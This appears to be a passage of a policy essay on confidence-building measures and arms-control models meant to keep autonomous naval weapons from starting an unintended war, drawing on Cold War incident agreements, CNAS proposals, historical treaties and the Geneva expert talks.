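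The channel was open and fairly busy in 2026. Officers from the two countries met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, shortly after a summit in Beijing, and reviewed how well both sides had followed the rules for encounters. A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The yearly maritime meeting was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Presidents Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* reports that the Chinese navy called the talks "candid, practical and constructive". The two sides also chose topics for 2027.

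These statements show that the officers are talking, but they include no figures on dangerous encounters. The underlying dispute also remains. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) quotes the Chinese statement after the May meeting, in which China again opposed "close-in reconnaissance". Talks are also easier to hold around a summit at which both leaders want good relations. The harder test will be whether China continues the meetings after the next dispute over Taiwan.

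### India and China on their border

India and China have several agreements to reduce tension along their disputed border, including limits on military build-ups there. A 1996 agreement forbids opening fire within two kilometres of the line that separates their forces. In June 2020 soldiers from the two armies fought in the Galwan valley, mainly with fists, stones and clubs, and 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died.

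CNAS concludes that the agreements did not prevent the fighting but may have kept the number of deaths down because the troops did not use their guns. This is plausible, although fear of a larger war might also have restrained them. The same kind of rule would not give an armed uncrewed vessel a milder way to fight. If A's vessel in the strait mistakes a frigate for an attacker, it can only fire a missile or do nothing, unless its designers have given it another option.

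The clash had lasting effects. By 2024, according to CNAS, both sides were regularly breaking the agreements, and some Indians thought them nearly meaningless. One violation can make a government less willing to keep its other promises, so a set of linked agreements may fail together.

### Conditions for success

| Agreement | Main content | Incident it did not prevent | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
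| US-Soviet, 1972 | Rules of conduct on the high seas and a yearly naval review | Ramming off Crimea, 1988 | Admirals discussed it within four months, and the governments settled the dispute in 1989 |
| US-China, 1998 | Regular talks with few detailed rules | EP-3 collision, 2001 | One special meeting after five months, with other contacts suspended for over a year |
| US-China memoranda and the code for encounters, 2014 | Voluntary rules of conduct | Close pass in the Taiwan Strait, 2023 | China had already suspended the regular talks |
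| India-China border agreements | Limits on forces and on the use of weapons | Deadly clashes from 2020 | Both sides regularly broke the agreements |

The American and Soviet navies both wanted to keep watching each other and to sail wherever they liked, so both stood to lose from harassment. But China met American surveillance ships mainly near its own coast and wanted them to leave. Redden and Saunders thought in 2012 that this might change within 10 to 15 years, as China's navy operated farther from home and needed the same protection. That period is nearly over, and China may now have more to gain from the rules, but it still objected to American operations near its coast after the talks of November 2025 and May 2026.

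It also helped that the 1972 rules covered conduct each side could observe. A crew knows when someone has shone a searchlight on its bridge, and can now film it. Neither navy had to trust the other's account of its intentions. Such rules will be harder to extend to uncrewed systems because their autonomy settings are invisible from outside.

Naval officers ran the channel, and because they shared a profession they could discuss an incident without reopening the political quarrel behind it. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that the channel changed the two navies' behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did, and that in the 1980s it became the only direct contact between the two militaries. The Soviet navy also had reason to protect it because no other Soviet service had such a relationship with an American counterpart, which gave the navy prestige at home. But officers can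 use a channel only while their governments leave it open. The United States went ahead with its 1980 meeting despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while China suspended its talks with the United States in 2022 over Taiwan. CNAS argues that China treats military contact as a reward for good American behaviour, so the channel is likely to close when it is most useful.

Finally, the 1972 agreement did not change the balance of forces. A captain who broke a rule might get a better look at a carrier, but his navy gained no lasting advantage, so neither side had much reason to cheat. By contrast, a side that secretly moves more troops to the Indian border than the agreements allow might take and hold ground. Still, even rules of conduct can seem to affect the balance. Pedrozo objected to an agreement with China partly because the prestige might win the Chinese navy a larger share of the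 defence budget.

Only one of these cases is a clear long-term success, so we cannot tell which of the conditions are essential. The 1972 agreement also dealt with ships and aircraft that both navies had operated for decades. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Cold War measures are unlikely to succeed today unless states adapt them. They also point out that states without combat experience of a new technology cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of warfare.

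## Proposed rules for encounters between autonomous systems

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to adapt the Cold War measures to machines. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and ground vehicles behave near another country's forces. They offered it for discussion without specifically advocating it. In 2024 CNAS published a more detailed package for uncrewed ships and aircraft, written with the United States and China in mind.

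Horowitz and Scharre start from the fact that machines cannot interpret vague orders. A government can tell a captain to defend its claims without starting a war, and expect the captain to work out what that means when a fishing boat gets in the way. An autonomous vessel follows its program even in situations its commander never imagined. Any restraint must be programmed before it sails, and a rival cannot read the program.

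### What an autonomous ship would have to do

Besides the Incidents at Sea Agreement, Horowitz and Scharre use an older model, maritime prize law, which European states developed mainly between the 15th and 19th centuries. Warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) spent long periods out of contact with their governments, so the law fixed in advance which ships they could attack, how they had to mark their own ships and how they had to treat captured crews. An autonomous vessel that has lost its radio link is similarly out of contact.

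Under the proposed agreement, an autonomous ship or aircraft would follow known rules of conduct when it met foreign forces. Its owner might also give notice before sending such systems into a disputed area and answer questions through a military channel, perhaps with a hotline for use during an incident. Horowitz and Scharre do not think the agreement has to be legally binding, but they expect governments would need to put it in writing.

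A country could tell whether another was keeping to these rules by watching how its systems behave, without inspecting their software. B's officers cannot tell from their bridge whether A's vessel is in automatic mode, but they can observe how close it comes, whether it answers the radio and whether it fires first.

The most important rule for preventing unintentional war is what Horowitz and Scharre call a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous system fires only after someone has fired on it. A country could announce this policy on its own. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to a driver announcing which side of the road he will use, which works as long as the other drivers also want to avoid a crash. If every country adopted the policy and all the weapons worked properly, no autonomous system would fire first.

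Ideally, breaking a rule would hurt whoever broke it. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. The shoot-second rule doesn't work this way when the first salvo could decide a battle. CNAS argues that between navies with similar technology and training, the larger one almost always wins, but that a smaller one can become the larger within minutes by striking first. If a fleet of eight ships sinks five of an enemy's ten, it then faces only five. Navies have abandoned restraints for similar reasons before. In the First World War, submarines could obey prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

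The rule would also have to define what counts as being fired on. In the legal scholars' hypothetical case of two fleets of underwater vehicles, jamming led to warning shots, and warning shots led to missiles. Both fleets could have been obeying a shoot-second rule if one side's programmers had classified jamming as an attack and the other's had classified warning shots as one. Even a precise definition could fail because of a faulty sensor. If the sensor registers sun glint as a rocket flame, the vessel will fire first while following its program correctly.

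A rival can also learn from a published rule how far it can go. If A's vessels fire only when fired on, B can ram them or tow them away without being shot at. CNAS notes that a country may provoke an uncrewed system to learn how its software reacts. Losing a vessel this way would harm A much less than a war, but A's navy would still see that risk as a reason to keep its rules secret.

### What a rival can check

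Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, wrote the 2024 package. It covers remotely piloted craft as well as autonomous ones because the difference between them is mostly software. He expects both countries to deploy large numbers of autonomous weapons at sea and in the air, so he concentrates on rules for using them rather than banning them. He also argues that two governments with little trust in each other should make rules only about things that each can check, since either may otherwise suspect violations that never happened. The table gives some of his examples.

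| A rival can often check | A rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| Where an uncrewed craft is and how it moves | Whether a person or software is controlling it |
| Whether it follows agreed rules in routine encounters | What it will do if someone attacks it or comes too close |
| Its lights, markings and broadcasts | Which state owns it and how many others are nearby |
| On some craft, whether it is armed | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |

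After the missile hit the frigate, most of what B's officers urgently needed to know would be in the right-hand column.

### Extending the agreements with China

The simplest measure is to amend existing agreements between the United States and China. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* explains that the 2014 memorandum on encounters relies on the Law of the Sea Convention and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea to define a military vessel. The convention describes a warship as having an officer in command and a crew. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) concludes that both the memorandum and the code appear to exclude uncrewed warships.

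Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it gives no guidance about blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link. Shugart sees the same gap in the 1972 agreement, and argues that the Russian pilots who harassed the American Reaper in 2023 would have violated that agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

New wording could reduce the risk that a machine, or an operator watching it from a distance, mistakes harassment for the start of an attack. The victim would usually notice a violation, because a blinded camera or a dead radio link is obvious, although it may be hard to prove who caused it. Both navies still have reasons to refuse. Jamming might be the quickest defence against a line of armed uncrewed vessels, and CNAS expects each side to attack the other's communications in a war. China also wants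 American surveillance away from its coast, and this rule would make surveillance by drone safer.

The general rules for avoiding collisions also need updating. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* points out that some existing agreements require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts around the clock. As of early 2024, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned to issue voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028.

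### Signals and markings

The frigate's captain and A's vessel had no way to communicate, so he could not find out what it was doing or explain why he had turned. CNAS proposes radio frequencies on which uncrewed craft and crewed ships could communicate where feasible. B would know at once whether a vessel answered. The military objection is that transmitting reveals a vessel's position. Small drones may also have no room for the equipment.

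Horowitz and Scharre also discuss markings such as paint, lights or radio broadcasts that are meant to show how autonomous a system is. These are harder to trust than a fighter pilot's tipped wing, which lets the other pilot see the missiles, because a light that means "autonomous" shows only that the owner switched it on. A state might use the light on a remotely piloted vessel to scare an adversary away, or leave it off an autonomous one so that an attack looked more like a human decision.

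Honest markings could also mislead, because many weapons have several modes and a foreign officer might not understand what each allows. The operator whose Patriot battery shot down the Hornet had misunderstood his own weapon's settings. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand may be more dangerous than no signal. It would be safer to limit markings to information that matters in every mode, such as how close other ships may come.

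### Areas without armed machines

Exclusion zones could prevent the first fatal shot by keeping weapons out of an area. Horowitz and Scharre suggest barring autonomous systems from demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that several countries claim. Shugart's narrower version would still let uncrewed craft enter certain areas, but only unarmed.

B could see whether A's vessels were in the area, but not always whether they were armed, because a closed launcher looks the same with or without a missile inside. Governments are also least willing to accept limits in disputed areas, since withdrawing weapons could look like giving up a claim. Shugart therefore doubts that the two countries would agree on permanent zones and suggests that either or both militaries could announce zones during a crisis.

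That may be easier to negotiate but harder to carry out. A put missiles in the strait to keep B away during such a week, and B might see their removal as backing down. If B announced a zone that covered only A's patrol area, A might take it as an ultimatum. The idea seems most promising where uncrewed craft mainly watch, because they can do that unarmed.

### Announcing a loss of control

Shugart also proposes that a military tell the other side when one of its uncrewed craft has "gone rogue", meaning that nobody effectively controls it any longer. This addresses both the risk that the other side misattributes a fault and the difficulty of recalling a weapon. In Leys's scenario, an American submarine that has lost contact sinks a Chinese cruiser two weeks into a ceasefire. If Washington had told Beijing which waters its missing submarines were in, the cruiser could have stayed away.

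B could not check whether A had really lost control. A might also hesitate to announce the loss of control, because B could then capture the vessel and A's navy would have to admit a failure in public. But a prompt warning might help A show later that it had acted reasonably.

The notice would be more believable if A also gave B permission to sink the vessel. A country only pretending to have lost control would be reluctant to sacrifice a working weapon. Such permission would be less convincing for cheap drones, which an attacker could easily afford to lose.

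### No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft

CNAS also proposes that both countries promise not to carry nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines. A navy could then capture or sink a wandering drone with less fear of hitting a nuclear weapon. Outsiders could not easily verify the promise, and one expert told CNAS that it might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether particular ships carry nuclear weapons. Some American commanders would give up little by accepting it. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he wanted a person aboard nuclear bombers.

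Either government could suspend every measure in the package except this one, at any time and for as long as it needed. That should make the package easier to accept, but it would also let a navy drop the other rules on the day it began to expect a fight.

### How experts tested the package

CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested a draft at a workshop in Washington, shortly after the Pentagon announced in 2023 that it would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Founders Pledge, a charitable funder that had given CNAS $100,000 for the project, published an account by a staff member who took part. The other participants included current and former US officials, military officers, diplomats, academics and AI experts.

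Jacquelyn Schneider, who also ran the Taiwan Strait games, designed the exercise with Shugart. In the scenario, set in 2030, China holds live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands, and the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides have large numbers of uncrewed craft in the area. The participants split into groups and discussed how the crisis might develop depending on which measures the two countries had adopted beforehand.

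They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then cheated. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would probably give up little by doing so, because it would program its vehicles much the same way anyway. He also thought that a public declaration would put pressure on China, and that predictable American behaviour would reduce accidents even if Chinese systems behaved badly, as a careful driver has fewer crashes even among reckless ones.

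Shugart also reports from the exercise that the measures may do little in a full-blown crisis, when both sides might want to use uncrewed craft to pressure each other without risking lives. This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's finding that officers respond mildly to the loss of a drone. That mild response does not help when a machine kills people, as A's vessel did.

The exercise is better evidence of what informed people thought of the package than of what effects the package would have. The participants had just discussed the draft with the people who wanted to improve it, and Founders Pledge lists no Chinese officers among the participants. The case for the United States acting alone depends heavily on how China would interpret an American declaration, and Shugart accepts that a declaration might make China more suspicious.

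CNAS nevertheless recommends starting with such a declaration, made with partners such as Australia, Japan and the Philippines. The United States would then negotiate small amendments with China and leave the more ambitious measures until last. China may resist inspections at that stage. According to CNAS, China tends to believe that verification favours the stronger party and that trust should come first, whereas Western governments typically use verification to build trust. Some Chinese officers may be more receptive. In 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

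### Publishing malfunctions

A government could also prepare its rivals for accidents by telling them how often its weapons fail. In Modern Diplomacy's *Publicizing the Bugs, Malfunctions, Failures, and Locations of Lethal AWS*, Zakariya Rahimi proposes that the United States publish the failures of its autonomous weapons and where it uses them. If one of these weapons then fired on a Chinese ship, China's leaders would know that the weapon had a history of errors and might hesitate before treating the shot as an attack.

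Such a record changes B's estimate of a, the chance of an accidental attack, in the formula p = d/(a + d), where p is the probability that an attack was deliberate. With the earlier values (d, the chance of a deliberate attack, is 0.01, and B's response threshold is 0.4), B strikes back if it believes that a is 0.01, which makes p 0.5, but waits if it learns that a is 0.04, which makes p 0.2.

Publishing a safety record can also make retaliation after an accident more likely. Suppose B thinks a is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.04. It uses the average, 0.025, so p is about 0.29 and B waits. If A then publishes a record showing that a is 0.01, p rises to 0.5 and B retaliates after an accident. Rahimi acknowledges that an attack by a weapon that rarely fails would look deliberate. The country with the least reliable weapons therefore gains the most from publishing, though it also has the most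 reason to keep its record secret.

A list of failures could show an enemy how to cause them. If A reported that its vessels mistake a certain kind of flare for a missile launch, B could carry those flares. Rahimi suggests waiting to report a fault until engineers have fixed it, which he expects to be quicker and cheaper for software than for hardware. But a corrected fault is weaker evidence that the next shot was an accident. A could instead publish how often its weapons fail and what kinds of mistake they make, without describing what triggers them. That would protect more secrets but give B less to check.

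Publishing the vessels' locations is riskier, because B could find and destroy them. Rahimi replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar exposure when they let each other monitor their nuclear forces. But those forces were generally harder to destroy in a surprise attack than a few patrol vessels would be. Instead, A could name only the broad area where the vessels operate, which would still let B brief its captains before they entered it.

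Rahimi accepts that a government could use a published history of failures to disguise an attack as a malfunction, but answers that it could falsely claim a malfunction without one. He also expects governments to avoid false claims, because nobody would then believe them after a real accident. That risk may not restrain a government that needs the excuse only once. But publication would give the other side a reason to doubt a claimed malfunction that looked nothing like any the government had reported before.

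### What governments have adopted

No government has adopted the full CNAS package. Most existing measures are promises countries make about their own weapons, and they don't cover how those weapons behave when they meet another country's.

The White House's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, passed in September 2026, so the 2023 text may not remain in force for long. Other policy is moving towards more autonomy. The Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Under the revised doctrine, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical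 operational decisions, but this describes current practice and does not rule out a change.

The autonomous warfare command that Hegseth ordered on 30 September would be the 12th US combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). If it became responsible for most American autonomous weapons, its officers could be the obvious people for a rival to call after an accident.

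The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. It is not legally binding, but its measures include that endorsing states should be able to detect unintended behaviour in a deployed system and switch the system off, as A would need to do after the shot in the strait. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. Breaking Defense reports that more than 150 representatives of over 50 countries met near Washington in March 2024 to discuss how to put it into practice.

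China has taken part in a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but both it and the United States, the two countries that matter most in the Pacific, stopped endorsing the summit texts as these became more specific. About 60 countries, including both of them, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither China nor the United States did.

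They have made more progress in direct talks. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covers only a small part of the problem, because a clash like the one in the strait would begin with conventional weapons.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese statement referred to "AI incidents". Neither statement defined an incident, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover an autonomous patrol vessel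 that fires by mistake or only serious harm caused by civilian AI systems.

The channel was still being planned in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed a direct line for serious incidents among the aims of the talks. After the 19 November meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

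This would be the first understanding between the two presidents on AI in conventional war, but it is weak so far. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

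The wording also leaves out most of the cases that could start an unintentional war. Bessent said that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". A's government could keep that promise and still have the accident in the strait, because people decided to send the vessels there and a single patrol is hardly a major operation.

Armed forces that expect to fight without radio contact would resist a stricter promise. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend Taiwan, because jamming could cut off communication with them. A protocol for reporting accidents would not restrict such weapons, so it may be easier to agree on. *Trust by Design?*, a paper on military AI, lists such a protocol among the measures it considers urgent for the United States and China.

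### One shot, with and without the rules

A shoot-second rule would have prevented the original accident in the strait, because the frigate had only come too close. Suppose instead that the frigate turns to avoid the fishing boat, and A's vessel mistakes a flash from the boat's lamp for a missile launch. A's vessel fires back, as its program allows, and kills several sailors. The CNAS rules would not prevent this shot, but they would change what happens next.

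| Time after the hit | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | B jams A's control link to prevent another shot | B leaves the link alone |
| 3 minutes | A orders its vessels to stop, but the order does not reach them | A announces that it has lost control of one vessel and orders the others to stop |
| 6 minutes | B detects the other vessels' targeting radars, still switched on | B detects the radars switching off |
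| 10 minutes | B's officers advise striking back | B's officers advise waiting |

B's officers start with the same numbers in both cases. They think the attack is equally likely to have been deliberate or accidental, so p is 0.5. The response threshold is 0.4, as in the earlier example of navies with swarms, because the other vessels could sink the squadron. Without the rules, they should therefore strike.

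Under the rules, A's announcement lowers p, B's estimate of the probability that the attack was deliberate. Suppose A would make the announcement after 90 per cent of accidents and, falsely, after 45 per cent of deliberate attacks. Then p falls to one in three. The rule on radars raises the threshold, because vessels that have stopped looking for targets are less likely to fire a second salvo. If B's expected loss from waiting falls from 120 to 20, the threshold rises to 0.8.

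The radars matter more than the announcement. If attackers made the announcement as often as honest governments did, B would learn nothing from it and p would return to 0.5. B should then strike if the radars were still on but wait if they were off, because an attacker that switched off its radars would have given up much of its chance to fire again.

All of this depends on the first minute, when B's captain must leave the control link open even though he fears another missile. He might well refuse, and the package would let his government suspend the rule. Designers could make a refusal less dangerous by giving each vessel a separate channel that carries only the order to stop, so that B could jam everything else without blocking the order that would protect its own ships.

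## Arms-control models and the talks in Geneva

The CNAS package would govern how rival navies use their uncrewed craft, and either government could suspend almost all of it at will. A treaty could go further and limit the weapons themselves. States have discussed such limits in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, and its existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

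Governments have limited other weapons by banning a type, restricting how many are allowed or where they can be placed, and setting conditions on use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. To help prevent an unintentional war, a rule based on any of these models must work even though an autonomous vessel can look exactly like a remotely piloted one and a rival cannot see its software. It must also make accidents rarer or easier for the victim to recognise.

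### A ban on a type of weapon

The parties to the CCW adopted a protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995. It forbids them to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not to make or keep them. Armed forces kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, because the protocol exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate use. No army had fielded blinding lasers in large numbers when states agreed to the ban, although China was already offering a portable one for sale. No army has used them widely since.

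Campaigners often cite this protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. But armed forces gave up little by accepting it, since they had many other ways to disable a soldier. Autonomy would be much harder to give up, because it lets a weapon go on fighting when an enemy has jammed its radio link.

The protocol depends on what a laser's designers intended. If a similar ban covered autonomous weapons, A could say that it had designed its vessels for remote control and that the software only helped the operator track targets. The experts negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva chose a different test. On 4 September 2026 their chair recorded that they had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript that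 is not an official record. A vessel that can switch between remote and autonomous fire would therefore count as autonomous in either mode.

This definition removes an excuse, but it doesn't help a rival identify which vessels it covers, because a software update could add the capability.

The laser protocol has no inspections either, but violations leave some evidence, because a doctor can examine a blinded soldier. B cannot get comparable evidence from the wreckage of a missile.

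If both sides had obeyed a complete ban, the accident in the strait would not have happened as described, because someone in A would have had to approve the missile launch. People also approve mistaken shots, as the Patriot operators did in 2003, but a sailor watching a camera feed might have seen the fishing boat.

A ban that one side secretly broke could be more dangerous than no ban. In the earlier example, d, the chance of a deliberate attack, is 0.01. If A's autonomous vessels bring a, the chance of an accidental attack, to 0.04, and B knows about them, B puts the probability that an attack was deliberate at 0.2. If B believes that A is obeying the ban and that only human error can cause an accident, it might put a at 0.01 and that probability at 0.5. With a response threshold of 0.4, B would wait if it knew about the vessels and strike back if it believed A was obeying the ban. A could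 correct B's mistake only by admitting that it had broken the treaty, and it would have minutes to decide.

### Limits on numbers and places

In November 1990, 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, with lower limits for some regions. One of its stated aims was to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack.

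Inspectors could check these limits because the treaty defined weapons by features they could measure. A battle tank, for example, had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres. The parties exchanged data every year, inspected each other's bases, and destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons in the first few years.

The Soviet Union nonetheless looked for ways around the limits. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals. Afterwards it reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence and argued that naval troops did not count. The other parties objected, and Moscow gave way in 1991. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, complaining that NATO members had not ratified an updated version of the treaty, and withdrew in 2023. The treaty worked for about 15 years, mostly while relations were good.

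A similar treaty could limit both autonomous and remotely piloted vessels, so that inspectors could count armed uncrewed hulls without examining their software to tell the two types apart. A limit on autonomous vessels alone would be almost impossible to check. Suppose country A declares 50 remotely piloted vessels, 5 of which break the rules, and country B's inspectors may examine 10 chosen at random. If the violation is an extra missile launcher, the inspectors have a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it is a program that A can load after the inspectors leave, they have no chance of finding it, even if they examine all 50 vessels.

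Counting weapons also works badly for small drones, which a country can make by the thousand and store in any warehouse. It works much better for large patrol vessels.

Limits on the number of vessels would reduce both the encounters in which a vessel could make a mistake and the number of copies that share a faulty program, though they would not make any single vessel more reliable. They could also make waiting less dangerous for the victim. In the earlier example with swarms, the response threshold was 0.4. If a treaty halved A's force in the strait and so halved B's loss from waiting, from 120 to 60, the threshold would rise to 80/140, or 0.57. Officers who thought the attack equally likely to be deliberate or accidental should then wait.

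Of all the precedents, this one comes closest to addressing what theorists such as Altmann and Sauer fear, because it reduces the advantage of striking first. The Geneva experts have not taken it up, and their working draft of December 2025 does not limit how many autonomous weapons a state may own.

### Conditions on use

A naval contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, without anyone approving the explosion. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose from their moorings and drifted into the path of merchant ships. China, which was neutral, said the mines had killed several hundred of its civilians.

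A convention signed at The Hague in 1907 allowed contact mines under certain conditions. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it, and an anchored mine as soon as it broke loose. A navy that could no longer watch its anchored mines had to tell shipowners and other governments where the danger was, as soon as military needs allowed.

A similar rule for autonomous vessels would require them to hold fire or disarm themselves after a fixed time without contact. If the lost American submarine in Leys's scenario had stopped attacking after three days without orders, it would have been harmless well before the peace talks.

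An enemy could disarm a fleet by jamming its communications. This would be easy with a limit of an hour, so navies would probably refuse one that short. A limit of several days would let a vessel fight through jamming but would leave it dangerous for longer. The right limit depends on how quickly each navy expects to restore its communications, and navies keep such estimates secret.

States could adopt this rule without agreeing on what counts as autonomous, because a remotely piloted vessel that has lost contact with its pilot should also hold fire. B still could not check the timer in A's software without capturing a vessel. But A has its own reason to comply, since a vessel that nobody controls may attack A's ships or fishing boats. This gives the rule some protection against cheating that a ban lacks.

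The rule would reduce accidents only when the owner has lost contact with the weapon. In the strait, A's vessel was still in contact but misjudged the frigate. The duty to announce dangerous areas would help more with recognizing accidents, because B's captain would know that a missile from inside such an area might have come from a weapon that nobody was directing.

The 1907 convention on contact mines had a poor record in war. It applied only if every country in the war was a party, and Russia had not signed it, so it did not formally bind anyone in the First World War, when navies laid more than 200,000 mines. In 1939 Germany began to lay magnetic mines, which the convention did not cover because they explode without contact. The duty to give warning lasted better. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken the principles behind the convention by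 laying mines off Nicaragua in 1984 without notifying other countries' shipping. This history counts against rules that name one technology, and suggests that a duty to warn can survive even when the rest of an agreement has failed.

### The two-tier approach

Diplomats call the ICRC's proposal the two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. They would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate.

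In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed a July draft of the experts' report but listed two omissions. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It had also dropped a rule from earlier versions that would have restricted autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC reasons that a warship remains a military target, whereas a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

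The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals will acquire such weapons.

The ICRC's preferred restriction would protect civilians but could increase the risk of unintentional war. It would steer autonomous weapons towards warships, radars and missiles, which include the targets most likely to set off a war if a machine hits them by mistake during a crisis. A's vessel in the strait would comply because it attacks vessels, not people, and its target was a warship.

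The ban on unpredictable weapons might still cover A's vessel if A could not foresee how the vessel would treat a ship that turned to avoid a fishing boat. But A would judge this itself from its own tests, and nothing in the ICRC's working paper would let B see the results. As with the other rules that depend on software, B could judge whether A had broken this one only after an accident, and even then only by guessing.

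The restrictions in the second tier are more useful, because limits on time, area and the number of attacks would reduce the harm a faulty weapon could do. B could also check whether A was keeping to some of them. If A had announced that its vessels would patrol only the northern half of the strait, B could see on radar whether one had left that area.

### What the experts' draft does about escalation

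The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) met in Geneva between 2024 and 2026. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft dated 18 December, never mentions escalation or crises. Most of it restates or applies international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. It does mention "unintended engagements" as a risk that states should reduce through understandable displays, clear instructions and training.

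Several measures would nonetheless affect a crisis like the one in the strait, even though their purpose is to protect civilians.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it could do in the strait |
|---|---|
| Limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Make a faulty vessel stop after one shot |
| Stop a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention | Keep a vessel from learning to fire at a greater distance |
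| Make it possible to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in self-deactivation | Let A silence the rest of the line after the first hit |
| Test in realistic conditions and reduce automation bias | Find out beforehand that the vessel misjudges turning ships |
| Investigate incidents internally | Tell A what went wrong, without any duty to tell B |

These measures could reduce accidents if states carried them out, but the draft says only that states "should" take most of them. Nothing in it would help the victim recognise an accident. States would not have to give notice of a malfunction, open a channel to the other side, share a vessel's records or keep their weapons from firing first. The investigations also cover only incidents that may have broken humanitarian law, and a mistaken attack on a warship might not qualify, because a warship is a lawful target in war.

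Another problem is that humanitarian law applies to armed conflict, but in the strait the two countries are at peace until the missile hits. The draft refers in places to international law more generally, which includes the UN Charter's rules on the use of force, but it doesn't specify what those rules require of a machine on patrol in peacetime.

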